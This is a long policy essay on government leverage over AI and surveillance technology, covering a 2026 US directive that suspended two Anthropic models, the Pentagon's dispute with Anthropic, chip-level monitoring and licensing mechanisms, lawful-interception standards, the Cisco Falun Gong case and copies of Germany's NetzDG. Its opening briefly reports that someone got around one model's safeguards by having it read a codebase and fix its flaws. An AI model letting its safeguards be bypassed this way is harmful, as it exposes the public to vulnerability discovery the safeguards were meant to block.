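On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company called the flaws found this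 way minor and said other public models could find them too.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but the government did not publish its order, evidence or legal basis, so outsiders could not check either account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department has often done this for chip equipment going to China, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The act also exempts these decisions from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, which would have left Anthropic mainly with constitutional arguments.

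Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30 after a review. Access returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a public launch but limited the release at the government's request, though it objected to making this the normal process. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8. The executive order did not require OpenAI to wait, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models.

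The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it worries that the same secret process could let a president give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company that competes with one his family has invested in. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also sees potential for abuse. It warns that officials who start by asking for proof of safety could later extract concessions on speech.

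Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order should have made its framework mandatory. The two positions can be reconciled. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and transparent law. If a mandatory test had a published standard, a company could refuse an unrelated demand and prove that it had passed. Under the voluntary framework, it doesn't know what would count as passing. But a law would give every later administration a permanent power, and a slow appeals process would be little use for models that change so quickly.

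The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether companies can share their models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

The June directive also gave companies a reason to find out more about their users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. A company that already had passport records for all its users could have kept the models running for Americans. A rule about models can therefore lead companies to create identity records that make users easy to find.

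There is no public evidence that officials asked Anthropic in June for anything unrelated to safety. Some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out, because it was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over Anthropic's terms for military users, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

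According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk," implying that it was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions, implying that it was essential to national security.

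Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Congress passed the law he cited to stop adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military systems, and it does not authorize a boycott that broad. An early Lawfare analysis found only one publicly reported earlier use of this law or a related one.

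The government's best argument is that the military needs AI it can rely on in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a software company's approval. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argued in response to the California ruling that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

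That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. It's a much weaker reason to stop the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude, or to stop a defense contractor from using it for work unrelated to the military.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the government's own documents. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't change a model once the military has deployed it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that he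 thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the case was still ongoing in November.

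The same appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Even strong courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and national security is the reason officials are most likely to give for withdrawing a model.

Gregory, in *From oversight to coercion*, treats the dispute as evidence that authoritarian governments turn safety regulation into a way of making companies obey. The dispute supports a narrower conclusion, that officials can use a power meant for saboteurs as a bargaining threat. Hegseth used a procurement power, not an AI safety rule, and Anthropic could sue and publish its side. An approval system would give officials a similar threat that covers a company's sales to everyone, not only to the government and its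 contractors.

### Checking who rents computing power

Governments can also regulate the computers that AI runs on. Most developers rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep the records for at least two years after an account closed. They would also tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

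The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an order from Trump's first term, which stayed in force.

The proposal had a reasonable purpose, since a hostile government could otherwise rent the chips that export controls prevent it from buying. It would have affected far fewer people than identity checks on chatbot users, but more than its title suggested. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, and many cloud customers are small. An exiled newspaper that rents an ordinary server would have ended up in the same records as a laboratory training a very large model. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt the newspaper.

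### What a chip could report

A hardware-enabled mechanism builds the check into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, most of which still need research. Advanced AI chips are a convenient place for such controls because few companies make them. In 2023 these chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and laptops.

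The least intrusive version shows roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

*maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The method could fail if someone extracted the key and put it in another device.

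The server's operator, perhaps the chipmaker or a government, learns the chip's approximate region but nothing about the work it is doing. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it wasn't allowed to go.

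Other mechanisms would reveal more. A chip could report how much computing a training run used, how many other chips took part, or what data and techniques the developer used. A government might want this information to check that a company or another country was keeping to an agreed limit. It could also expose trade secrets, or show officials that a small group was training a chatbot on banned books.

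With offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid digital license. Whoever issues the licenses can stop the chip by refusing to renew its license, without visiting the data center or getting a court order in the country where it is located. The issuer could use the same refusal to stop a dangerous training run, shut down an uncensored chatbot, or put pressure on a foreign government in a trade dispute.

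O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. One reply is that the added harm is unclear, because governments can already demand a cloud provider's records, seize its servers or monitor its network. This reply is fairly convincing for location checks, because a large data center is hard to hide and a government learns little about its users from knowing which region it is in. The reply is weaker for detailed usage reports, which could reach officials automatically, without a separate demand that a company lawyer might contest. It is very weak for licensing, because existing surveillance doesn't let a government switch off a computer in another country.

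O'Gara and colleagues propose reports that would let an outsider verify a claim without seeing the developer's code or data. A chip's report could show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit and reveal nothing else about it. O'Gara and colleagues also want rules on who can receive the information and what they can do with it. Licensing needs further protection, because the issuer can stop the chip even if the license reveals nothing about how the chip is used. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before a license lapses would help, though probably not if the same government appointed all of them.

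Buyers also have reasons to distrust these features. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 chips it sold in China. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, and its security chief argued publicly against building in kill switches because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since Chinese customers are unlikely to buy chips that the US government can turn off.

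## Interception equipment sold abroad and the liability of its makers

China's regulator suspected Nvidia of hiding a way into its chips. Telephone networks have openly included built-in access since the 1990s, because governments wanted the police to be able to wiretap calls. Manufacturers then sold much the same equipment around the world, including to countries where no judge supervises the police.

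### How tapping became a standard feature

Police could tap an old copper telephone line by attaching a wire to it. Digital switches and mobile phones made this harder, and in the early 1990s the FBI warned Congress that it might lose the ability to carry out judge-approved wiretaps. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which gave telephone companies four years to make their networks tappable.

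Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a company must be able to separate one subscriber's calls from everyone else's and deliver them to the government away from the company's premises. It must do this unobtrusively and protect the privacy of calls the interception order doesn't cover. It must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the number at the other end.

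According to TR45's *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), a telecommunications standards paper, Congress wanted a narrow capability that wouldn't hold back new technology. CALEA therefore gives the police no power to dictate how a company designs its equipment, and it exempts "information services". A company doesn't have to decrypt what its customers encrypt unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Under the U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity*, an interception on the company's premises can begin only if there is a court order or other lawful authorization and one of the company's own employees takes part.

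That employee can ask to see the court order, and the company's lawyers can challenge it before a judge. But these safeguards depend on American law and the people who apply it, so they don't come with the tapping function when a foreign buyer purchases the switch.

Europe took a similar approach. In January 1995 the EU's governments adopted a resolution on what the police needed from telephone networks. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a non-profit body whose members include companies and governments, began turning those needs into technical specifications. ETSI's *ETR 331* (1996) set out requirements for a "handover interface", the connection between a telephone company and the police. Later standards gave the interface separate channels for instructions to start or stop a tap, details of who contacted whom and when, and the conversation itself.

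A common interface lets the police use the same monitoring equipment for every operator, and lets operators buy switches from competing manufacturers. Police forces, regulators, operators and manufacturers write the standards together, according to ETSI's *TC LI Lawful Interception* (2026), which attributes their use in a large number of countries to greater efficiency and lower cost. It also describes the standards as "exclusively of technical nature". That is accurate, and it is why they offer so little protection, since they specify how an order reaches the operator but leave each country to decide who can issue one and for which crimes.

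Manufacturers kept the tapping function in exported equipment for ordinary commercial reasons, and nobody at these companies had to decide to help a dictatorship. Designing one switch for every market costs less than removing a feature for some of them, and many governments won't license an operator whose network they can't tap.

### Iran, Greece and the United States

In 2008 Nokia Siemens Networks, a joint venture between Finland's Nokia and Germany's Siemens, supplied Iran's main telephone company with a monitoring center. This is the equipment on the officials' side of the interface, which they use to listen to calls and store them. In June 2009 the authorities arrested thousands of Iranians who were protesting the official result of a presidential election. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Iran was inspecting internet traffic on a huge scale, partly with the joint venture's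 technology. The company replied that it had supplied equipment only for monitoring local voice calls, and nothing for inspecting or censoring the internet.

Outsiders could not settle that dispute, but even the company's own version is troubling, because a government that is rounding up protesters can find many of them by listening to telephone calls. Isa Saharkhiz, a journalist arrested a few weeks after the election, sued in the United States in 2010, alleging that the authorities had used the company's equipment to locate him. He and his son dropped the case later that year, so no court examined the evidence.

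In June 2010 a company executive, Barry French, told members of the European Parliament that his company should have understood the situation in Iran better. He considered monitoring centers, where officials listen, more problematic than the tapping function inside a network, which nearly every government requires. The distinction is a good one because a company can refuse to supply monitoring centers and still sell telephone networks, which it could hardly do if it refused to supply the tapping function.

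By then Nokia Siemens had already sold its monitoring-center unit. An investment fund bought it in March 2009, and it became a company called Trovicor. The centers already in use stayed in place. In 2011 Bloomberg News reported that jailers in Bahrain had beaten an activist and that interrogators had confronted him with transcripts of his text messages. The interrogators had obtained the transcripts through a center that Siemens had sold and the later owners of the business had maintained.

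In Greece, intruders without legal authority listened to more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network from about mid-2004 until March 2005, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson supplied the network's switches, and their standard software included interception functions. Vodafone had not bought the additional software for managing those functions, which made it harder to notice that someone else was using them. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million and also fined Ericsson's Greek company. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former American embassy employee in 2015, but no court has convicted anyone of the tapping.

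The United States had a similar failure on a much larger scale. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government, had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. China denied involvement. The hackers stole call records and obtained the private communications of a smaller number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information about surveillance that American courts had ordered. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

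Officials responded by advising people to use encrypted messaging, which the police generally can't read with a wiretap. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, ruled that CALEA requires them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership, arguing that the ruling was based on a misreading of the law.

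Built-in access can therefore fail because the intended user abuses it, as in Iran, or because an outsider takes it over, as in Greece. Independent judges help a lot against police abuse, but they can do little about hackers, who act without court orders. Both takeovers happened in democracies. In Greece, a company was harmed by a tapping function it had never used, which is a good reason to leave out access that nobody needs yet.

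### What the Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged

A lawful wiretap starts with a particular suspect, but the plaintiffs in a long lawsuit against Cisco, an American maker of internet equipment, described a system that searched a whole country for members of one religion.

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that began in China in the 1990s. The government banned it in 1999, and officials have detained and tortured many of its followers. On May 19, 2011, the Human Rights Law Foundation sued Cisco in California on behalf of 11 followers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Systems lawsuits (re China)*. The suit also named executives, including John Chambers, then the chief executive. It relied on Cisco's internal sales materials, the Taipei Times (2011) reported. A few weeks later, three jailed Chinese writers filed a separate suit in Maryland, which a judge dismissed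 in 2014. By the time of the appeal, the California case had 14 plaintiffs, 13 Chinese nationals and one American.

The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023) gives the fullest public account of the allegations. The plaintiffs allege that the Chinese authorities wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that would hold believers' addresses, finances, contacts and family details. They say Chinese companies couldn't build it at the time, and that in 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design.

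Cisco then allegedly created a library of "signatures", patterns of online behavior typical of Falun Gong followers. The system compared internet traffic with these patterns to identify individual users. It added them to databases that national, provincial and city police could all open. A follower's profile lasted a lifetime, and officers added to it after each interrogation. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco's engineers in San Jose kept the signatures up to date and that the company trained the officers who used them.

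Officers allegedly used this information while torturing people to try to make them renounce their beliefs. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, quotes the plaintiffs' account of a man whom officials tortured with ice water while bringing up his emails and a website he had created anonymously. The Human Rights Law Foundation (2021) called the Golden Shield "a custom-made system for religious persecution".

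Cisco denied almost all of this. In a blog post about the lawsuits, it wrote that it had never customized equipment to help any government censor content or track people. It compared the filtering features in its products to those American public libraries use to protect children. It also said it complied with American sanctions on sales to the Chinese police, though these block only specific equipment.

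| | The plaintiffs' account | Cisco's account |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Custom software with a library of Falun Gong patterns | The same equipment it sells everywhere |
| Sales material | Promised to help suppress Falun Gong | One slide, which merely listed the Chinese government's goals |
| Work after the sale | Upgrades, support and training for the police | Cisco does not operate or monitor public networks |

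The slide in the table came from a presentation that leaked in 2008. eWeek's *Cisco Denies China Censorship Complicity* quotes Mark Chandler, a senior vice president, telling a congressional committee that he "was appalled" to see it. A Cisco presentation from the same year, reviewed by the Associated Press, is harder to dismiss. In it, the company said its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web, according to *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026).

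That figure might have been a salesperson's boast about an ordinary filter. A filter that blocks pornography in a library can also block a religious website if the customer adds its address to a list, and the manufacturer may never know. But a set of Falun Gong signatures is useful only for finding Falun Gong. If Cisco wrote the signatures and kept updating them, it did much more than sell routers to a bad customer. A trial could have established which account was right, but the case never reached trial.

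### How the courts decided the case

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The American plaintiff, Charles Lee, also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows lawsuits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. Neither Cisco nor its executives had tortured anyone, so the plaintiffs had to argue that both laws cover aiding and abetting, or helping someone else commit the wrong.

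The trial judge, Edward Davila, dismissed the case in 2014. He found it plausible that the police had used Cisco's custom software to track believers, but he wasn't convinced that the company could be sued in the United States over abuses in China (Bloomberg, 2023).

In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived most of the lawsuit against Cisco. At that stage the judges had to assume that the allegations were true. They held that a company is liable for assisting a crime if its help had a substantial effect on the crime and it knew what it was assisting. Cisco argued that its tools had lawful uses. In response, the court cited a British tribunal's conviction, after the Second World War, of men who had sold the pesticide Zyklon B knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. It also cited the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, whose help to rebels in Sierra Leone included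 satellite phones.

By that reasoning, even an off-the-shelf product could make its seller liable. Customization would still matter, because it is good evidence of what the seller knew. The plaintiffs had other evidence of knowledge, including shareholder resolutions about human rights from 2002 onward and the State Department's yearly reports of torture.

Courts disagree about whether knowledge is enough. Some require that the helper acted with the purpose of bringing about the crime, which is much harder to prove against a company that mainly wanted the contract. The Ninth Circuit thought the allegations would probably meet that test too. Cisco asked the Supreme Court to settle the issue, but the justices left that question out when they took the case in January 2026 (*Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I*, 2026).

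The Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on June 23, 2026, holding by six votes to three that federal judges can't create any new right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. As a result, foreigners can no longer use the statute to sue torturers or the companies that help them. The court left in place only claims for three wrongs that lawyers recognized in the 18th century: piracy, offenses against ambassadors, and violations of safe conduct, a government's promise to let a foreigner travel unharmed.

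Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that the statute gives courts the power to hear cases but doesn't give anyone a right to sue. Creating such rights is Congress's job. The cases also require American judges to rule on the conduct of foreign governments, which can interfere with diplomacy, and Congress had already provided a narrower remedy in the torture law. In 2004 the court had suggested that judges might recognize new claims in a small class of cases, but Barrett wrote that this class is "a null set," meaning that it contains no cases.

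Eight justices agreed that the torture law doesn't cover aiding and abetting. They included Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had dissented on the older statute. The law doesn't mention helpers, and the majority thought that to "subject" a person to torture means to cause it, which is narrower than assisting it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points. She doubted that the lawsuit would damage relations with China, since Congress and successive administrations had condemned the persecution for years. China was not a party to the case and had not objected to it, though it had objected to an earlier one. She also pointed out that only about 300 suits had been filed under the statute by 2022, and that 52 had succeeded. A judge could dismiss any particular case that did threaten American diplomacy.

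Sotomayor's best argument is that the statute mentions neither piracy nor torture, so it is odd that courts can still hear claims for piracy and two other wrongs but not for torture. The majority replied that lawyers in 1789 believed judges discovered these three wrongs in existing law rather than inventing them. That explains why the three are old, but it is a less convincing reason to refuse a claim for torture, which every government now accepts is illegal. Sotomayor also argued that, under the torture law, a company that equips a torture chamber does "subject" people to torture. No other justice joined that part of her opinion.

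Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes who supported the plaintiffs in a brief, thinks the decision "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to help repressive governments. This slightly overstates the effect, because export laws and sanctions still apply, and victims can try state or foreign courts. But the main federal route to compensation is gone. Three weeks after the ruling, the defense contractor CACI (2026) was already relying on it in an appeals court. A jury had ordered the company to pay $42 million to three Iraqis whom American forces had held at Abu Ghraib prison.

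Congress could restore these claims by adding liability for aiding and abetting to either law. The justices ruled only on whether anyone could bring such claims, not on whether the allegations against Cisco were true.

### French prosecutions and export controls

Two French cases show what a criminal investigation can do instead. In 2007 Amesys, a French technology company, agreed to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic. When the regime lost Tripoli in August 2011, reporters found files of people's private messages in an abandoned monitoring center. Human rights groups filed a criminal complaint in Paris that October. Investigating judges did not charge Amesys and several executives with complicity in torture until June 2021, almost ten years later. In France such a charge is a formal step in an investigation, not a finding of guilt.

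Amesys argued that it had signed the contract when Western governments were working with Libya against terrorism. That is true, but the case suggests that a seller can't safely infer much from its government's good relations with a buyer. In 2014, after the scandal, a successor business sold an updated version of the technology to Egypt, partly through a company in Dubai.

Qosmos, another French firm, supplied internet traffic inspection technology to a European group building a surveillance system for Syria. Qosmos said it had pulled out in 2011, before the system worked. French judges investigated the company for complicity in torture but ended the case without charges. Complicity is hard to prove when nobody can show that the equipment was used on a victim.

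Export controls are meant to stop a sale before the equipment harms anyone. The main international list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries, not including China, agree on which military and dual-use goods should require an export license. Each government applies the list through its own law and decides on licenses itself, so one member can approve a sale that another would refuse.

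In December 2013, after the Libyan and Syrian revelations, the members added two kinds of surveillance technology. One was equipment and software used to deliver or control "intrusion software", which secretly extracts data from a phone or computer. The other was internet surveillance systems that can do all of the following: work on a very large network, extract and index people's communications, search them by personal details such as a name or address, and map who knows whom.

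The narrow definition sensibly keeps ordinary routers off the list, since the internet depends on them. The Golden Shield, as the plaintiffs described it, would probably have met the definition. The definition of intrusion software caused more trouble. When the United States proposed rules based on it in 2015, security researchers objected that they would need licenses to share information about software flaws. The final American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed on the list.

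An export control list always misses some products, so Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, also covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". These are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. An exporter needs a license if the authorities warn it that such a product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a use, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license.

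This clause rightly focuses on the buyer's likely conduct. Its weakness is that it relies on the exporter to do the checking, and the exporter could lose a contract if it finds a problem. The term "specially designed" is also open to dispute, since a company can say that it designed its product to manage network traffic and that surveillance is only one of its uses.

Public enforcement has been sparse. In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which had already collapsed, with selling spyware to Turkey without the license required by the Wassenaar additions. An American case exposed the problem of resale. Computerlinks, a distributor in Dubai, told the American manufacturer Blue Coat that some internet-filtering devices were for Iraq and Afghanistan, then sent them to Syria. In 2013, Computerlinks agreed to pay a $2.8 million penalty.

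The threat of losing American suppliers has probably changed makers' behavior more than prosecution has. In February 2024 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Sandvine, a Canadian network company, because the Egyptian government had used its products to monitor the web and target critics. By October, Sandvine had left 32 countries and promised to leave another 24, and the department lifted the restrictions. That took eight months, compared with almost ten years for prosecutors to charge Amesys.

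### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel is built-in access, because an AI company that keeps conversations and sets up a channel for police requests has created something like a handover interface. CALEA requires companies to isolate one subscriber after the police obtain authorization, but an AI safety filter scans everyone's messages to find suspects. In structure, the filter is more like the alleged signature library, although its purpose is usually much better. Someone who controls the filter can change that purpose by replacing the examples of threats with examples of banned prayers.

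Stolen safety records could do the same kind of damage as the Salt Typhoon thefts. If an AI company keeps a list of accounts the police have asked it to preserve, a hacker who copies the list learns whom the police suspect. The company should protect that list at least as carefully as its users' conversations.

Standards are likely to spread in a similar way. ETSI is already working on the technical interface for the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, under which authorities in one member state can demand stored data directly from a provider in another. If AI companies adopt a common format for handing over chats, they will save honest police forces time but also remove a practical obstacle for dishonest ones. Engineers could build some protection into the format, such as a required field naming the judge who approved the request. A government without independent judges could fill in the field falsely,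 but the company would at least have a specific claim to check.

The resale problem applies most directly to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers have even less control than the makers of monitoring centers, who could at least withhold maintenance. A government can train such a model to recognize dissent and run it on its own computers without telling the developer. A developer can also lose control of a closed model installed on a customer's system, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

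The comparison fails for a model that people use over the internet, because the AI company runs the service itself. Cisco could say that it didn't operate its customers' networks, and Ericsson didn't run Vodafone's. The AI company can see at least some misuse, and years after the sale it can still change the filter or cut off a customer without an export official having to recover a machine from another country. The drawback is that, unlike Ericsson, which had no Greek phone calls to give anyone, the company also holds its users' conversations and could hand them over.

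Control also makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, logs showing that a police ministry was using a chatbot to identify believers would have been strong evidence. That test might encourage some companies to avoid finding out by keeping no logs, which would protect ordinary users but also hide abusive customers. Since June 2026, American companies have had less reason to worry about such lawsuits at home. If a foreign government asks one of them to add a detector for a banned religion, the decision will depend mostly on the company's own policy and on whether an export official considers the detector a surveillance product.

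## Safety laws copied by other governments

A government can copy another country's safety law, leave out the parts that protected people, and cite the original when critics object. Unlike buying equipment such as a telephone switch, copying a law is free and needs no export license.

The best-studied example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, usually called NetzDG. It covers social media, not AI, but like several of the AI rules described above, it makes private companies judge what their users write, under threat of a fine.

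### What the German law did in Germany

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), known as NetzDG, lists about 20 existing crimes, including incitement to hatred, threats, the display of Nazi symbols and personal insult, and created no new speech crimes. After a complaint, a network with at least two million registered users in Germany had to remove a post within 24 hours if it was "manifestly unlawful", and generally within seven days if it was otherwise unlawful. The network also had to give its reasons to the complainant and the post's author. The basic maximum fine was €5 million, but another German law multiplies it by ten for companies, which is why most accounts give the figure as €50 million.

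The act had some safeguards. A network could send a difficult case to an independent review body. The Federal Office of Justice had to get a court to rule that a post was unlawful before it could base a fine on a network's failure to remove it. The office could fine a network only for systematic failure, not for a single wrong decision.

Critics still had good reasons to object. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote to the German government that "insult" and "defamation" were too vague and depended on context that platforms couldn't assess. Companies also had a reason to delete doubtful posts, since they risked a fine only for leaving up too much.

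The companies left most of the reported posts up. Mchangama and Alkiviadou (2020) report in *The Digital Berlin Wall* that in the first half of 2020, YouTube removed 23% of the items reported under NetzDG, Facebook 38% and Twitter 16%. These figures don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and they cover only a small part of what the companies removed. Facebook deleted 2,308 items under NetzDG in those six months, but more than 20 million worldwide under its own hate speech rules in the second quarter alone. Mchangama and Alkiviadou suspect that NetzDG and the laws that copied it affected speech mainly by pushing companies to tighten such rules.

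The German authorities were restrained. Friehe (2020), head of the Federal Office of Justice, told parliament in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020* that his office had opened about 1,440 cases and issued one fine, of €2 million, against Facebook for an incomplete transparency report. Facebook contested it. The office had not fined any company for leaving a post up.

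The law may even have reduced hate speech. Andres and Slivko (2021) found that hate speech declined in German tweets about migration but did not change in tweets on other subjects. Matthias Kettemann, a legal scholar who considered the law unconstitutional, conceded in an interview for CPJ's *Germany revisits influential internet law as amendment raises privacy implications* (2020) that there was no evidence it had been disastrous for free speech.

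In June 2020 Germany's parliament amended its social media law, NetzDG, to require a version of the police referrals that AI companies now make voluntarily. If a large network removed a post after a complaint and saw concrete signs of certain crimes, it had to send the post to the federal police, along with the username, the IP address and the time the user was last active. Google and Meta sued, partly because the police would end up storing data about people who had done nothing illegal. In March 2022, a month after the duty took effect, a court in Cologne ruled that the two companies did not have to comply. According to *Cologne Administrative Court* (Etteldorf, 2022), the court relied on an EU principle that lets an internet company follow the rules of the member state where it is established. German users were therefore protected by a rule about trade within the EU, which a country outside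 the EU would not adopt by copying NetzDG.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has no 24-hour deadline, replaced most of NetzDG in February 2024. *Mixed feelings* (2024), by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, welcomed the change for countries that had had no such law but called it a setback for German users. The main duty left under NetzDG is to name someone in Germany who can receive legal documents. The authorities have had trouble enforcing even this duty. They fined Telegram €5.125 million in 2022 for lacking such a contact and a proper way to complain, but heise online's *Wrong recipient* reports that a court in Bonn overturned the fines because they were addressed to the wrong company. The authorities could still appeal.

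### How many countries copied it

*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), a study from the Danish think tank Justitia, identified 13 countries that had adopted or proposed laws broadly similar to NetzDG. Justitia's 2020 study of the same name added 11 countries and also counted Egypt, for a total of 25. Freedom House, an American group that rates political and civil freedom, classed only four of the 25 as free.

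"Similar" covers a lot here. Of the 11 countries added in 2020, only four (Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey) had referred to the German law. Two had an indirect link, and the other five had none beyond the subject and general approach. Sorting all 25 countries by link and by rating gives this table:

| Link to NetzDG | Free | Partly free | Not free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials or documents cited it | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
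| Indirect | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| None found | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The share of countries rated "not free" is about the same whether or not they cited Germany (five of 13, compared with four of ten). We would expect this if governments that want to control speech pass such laws with or without a German example. The timing also makes German influence less likely in some cases. Cambodia began work on its law in 2010, and Kenya's guidelines took effect three months before Germany's NetzDG.

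Later accounts tend to drop these distinctions. *Germany's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, describes NetzDG as a template for laws in at least 13 countries, including India. However, Justitia found no reference to the German law in India's proposal.

The indirect links to Germany's NetzDG are also weak. The senator behind Nigeria's 2019 bill was accused of plagiarizing Singapore's law on online falsehoods. Singapore's government had discussed NetzDG in a policy paper, but its law lets a minister order corrections, which NetzDG did not. Nigeria's bill is therefore good evidence that governments copy each other's laws, but it does little to show that they copied Germany's.

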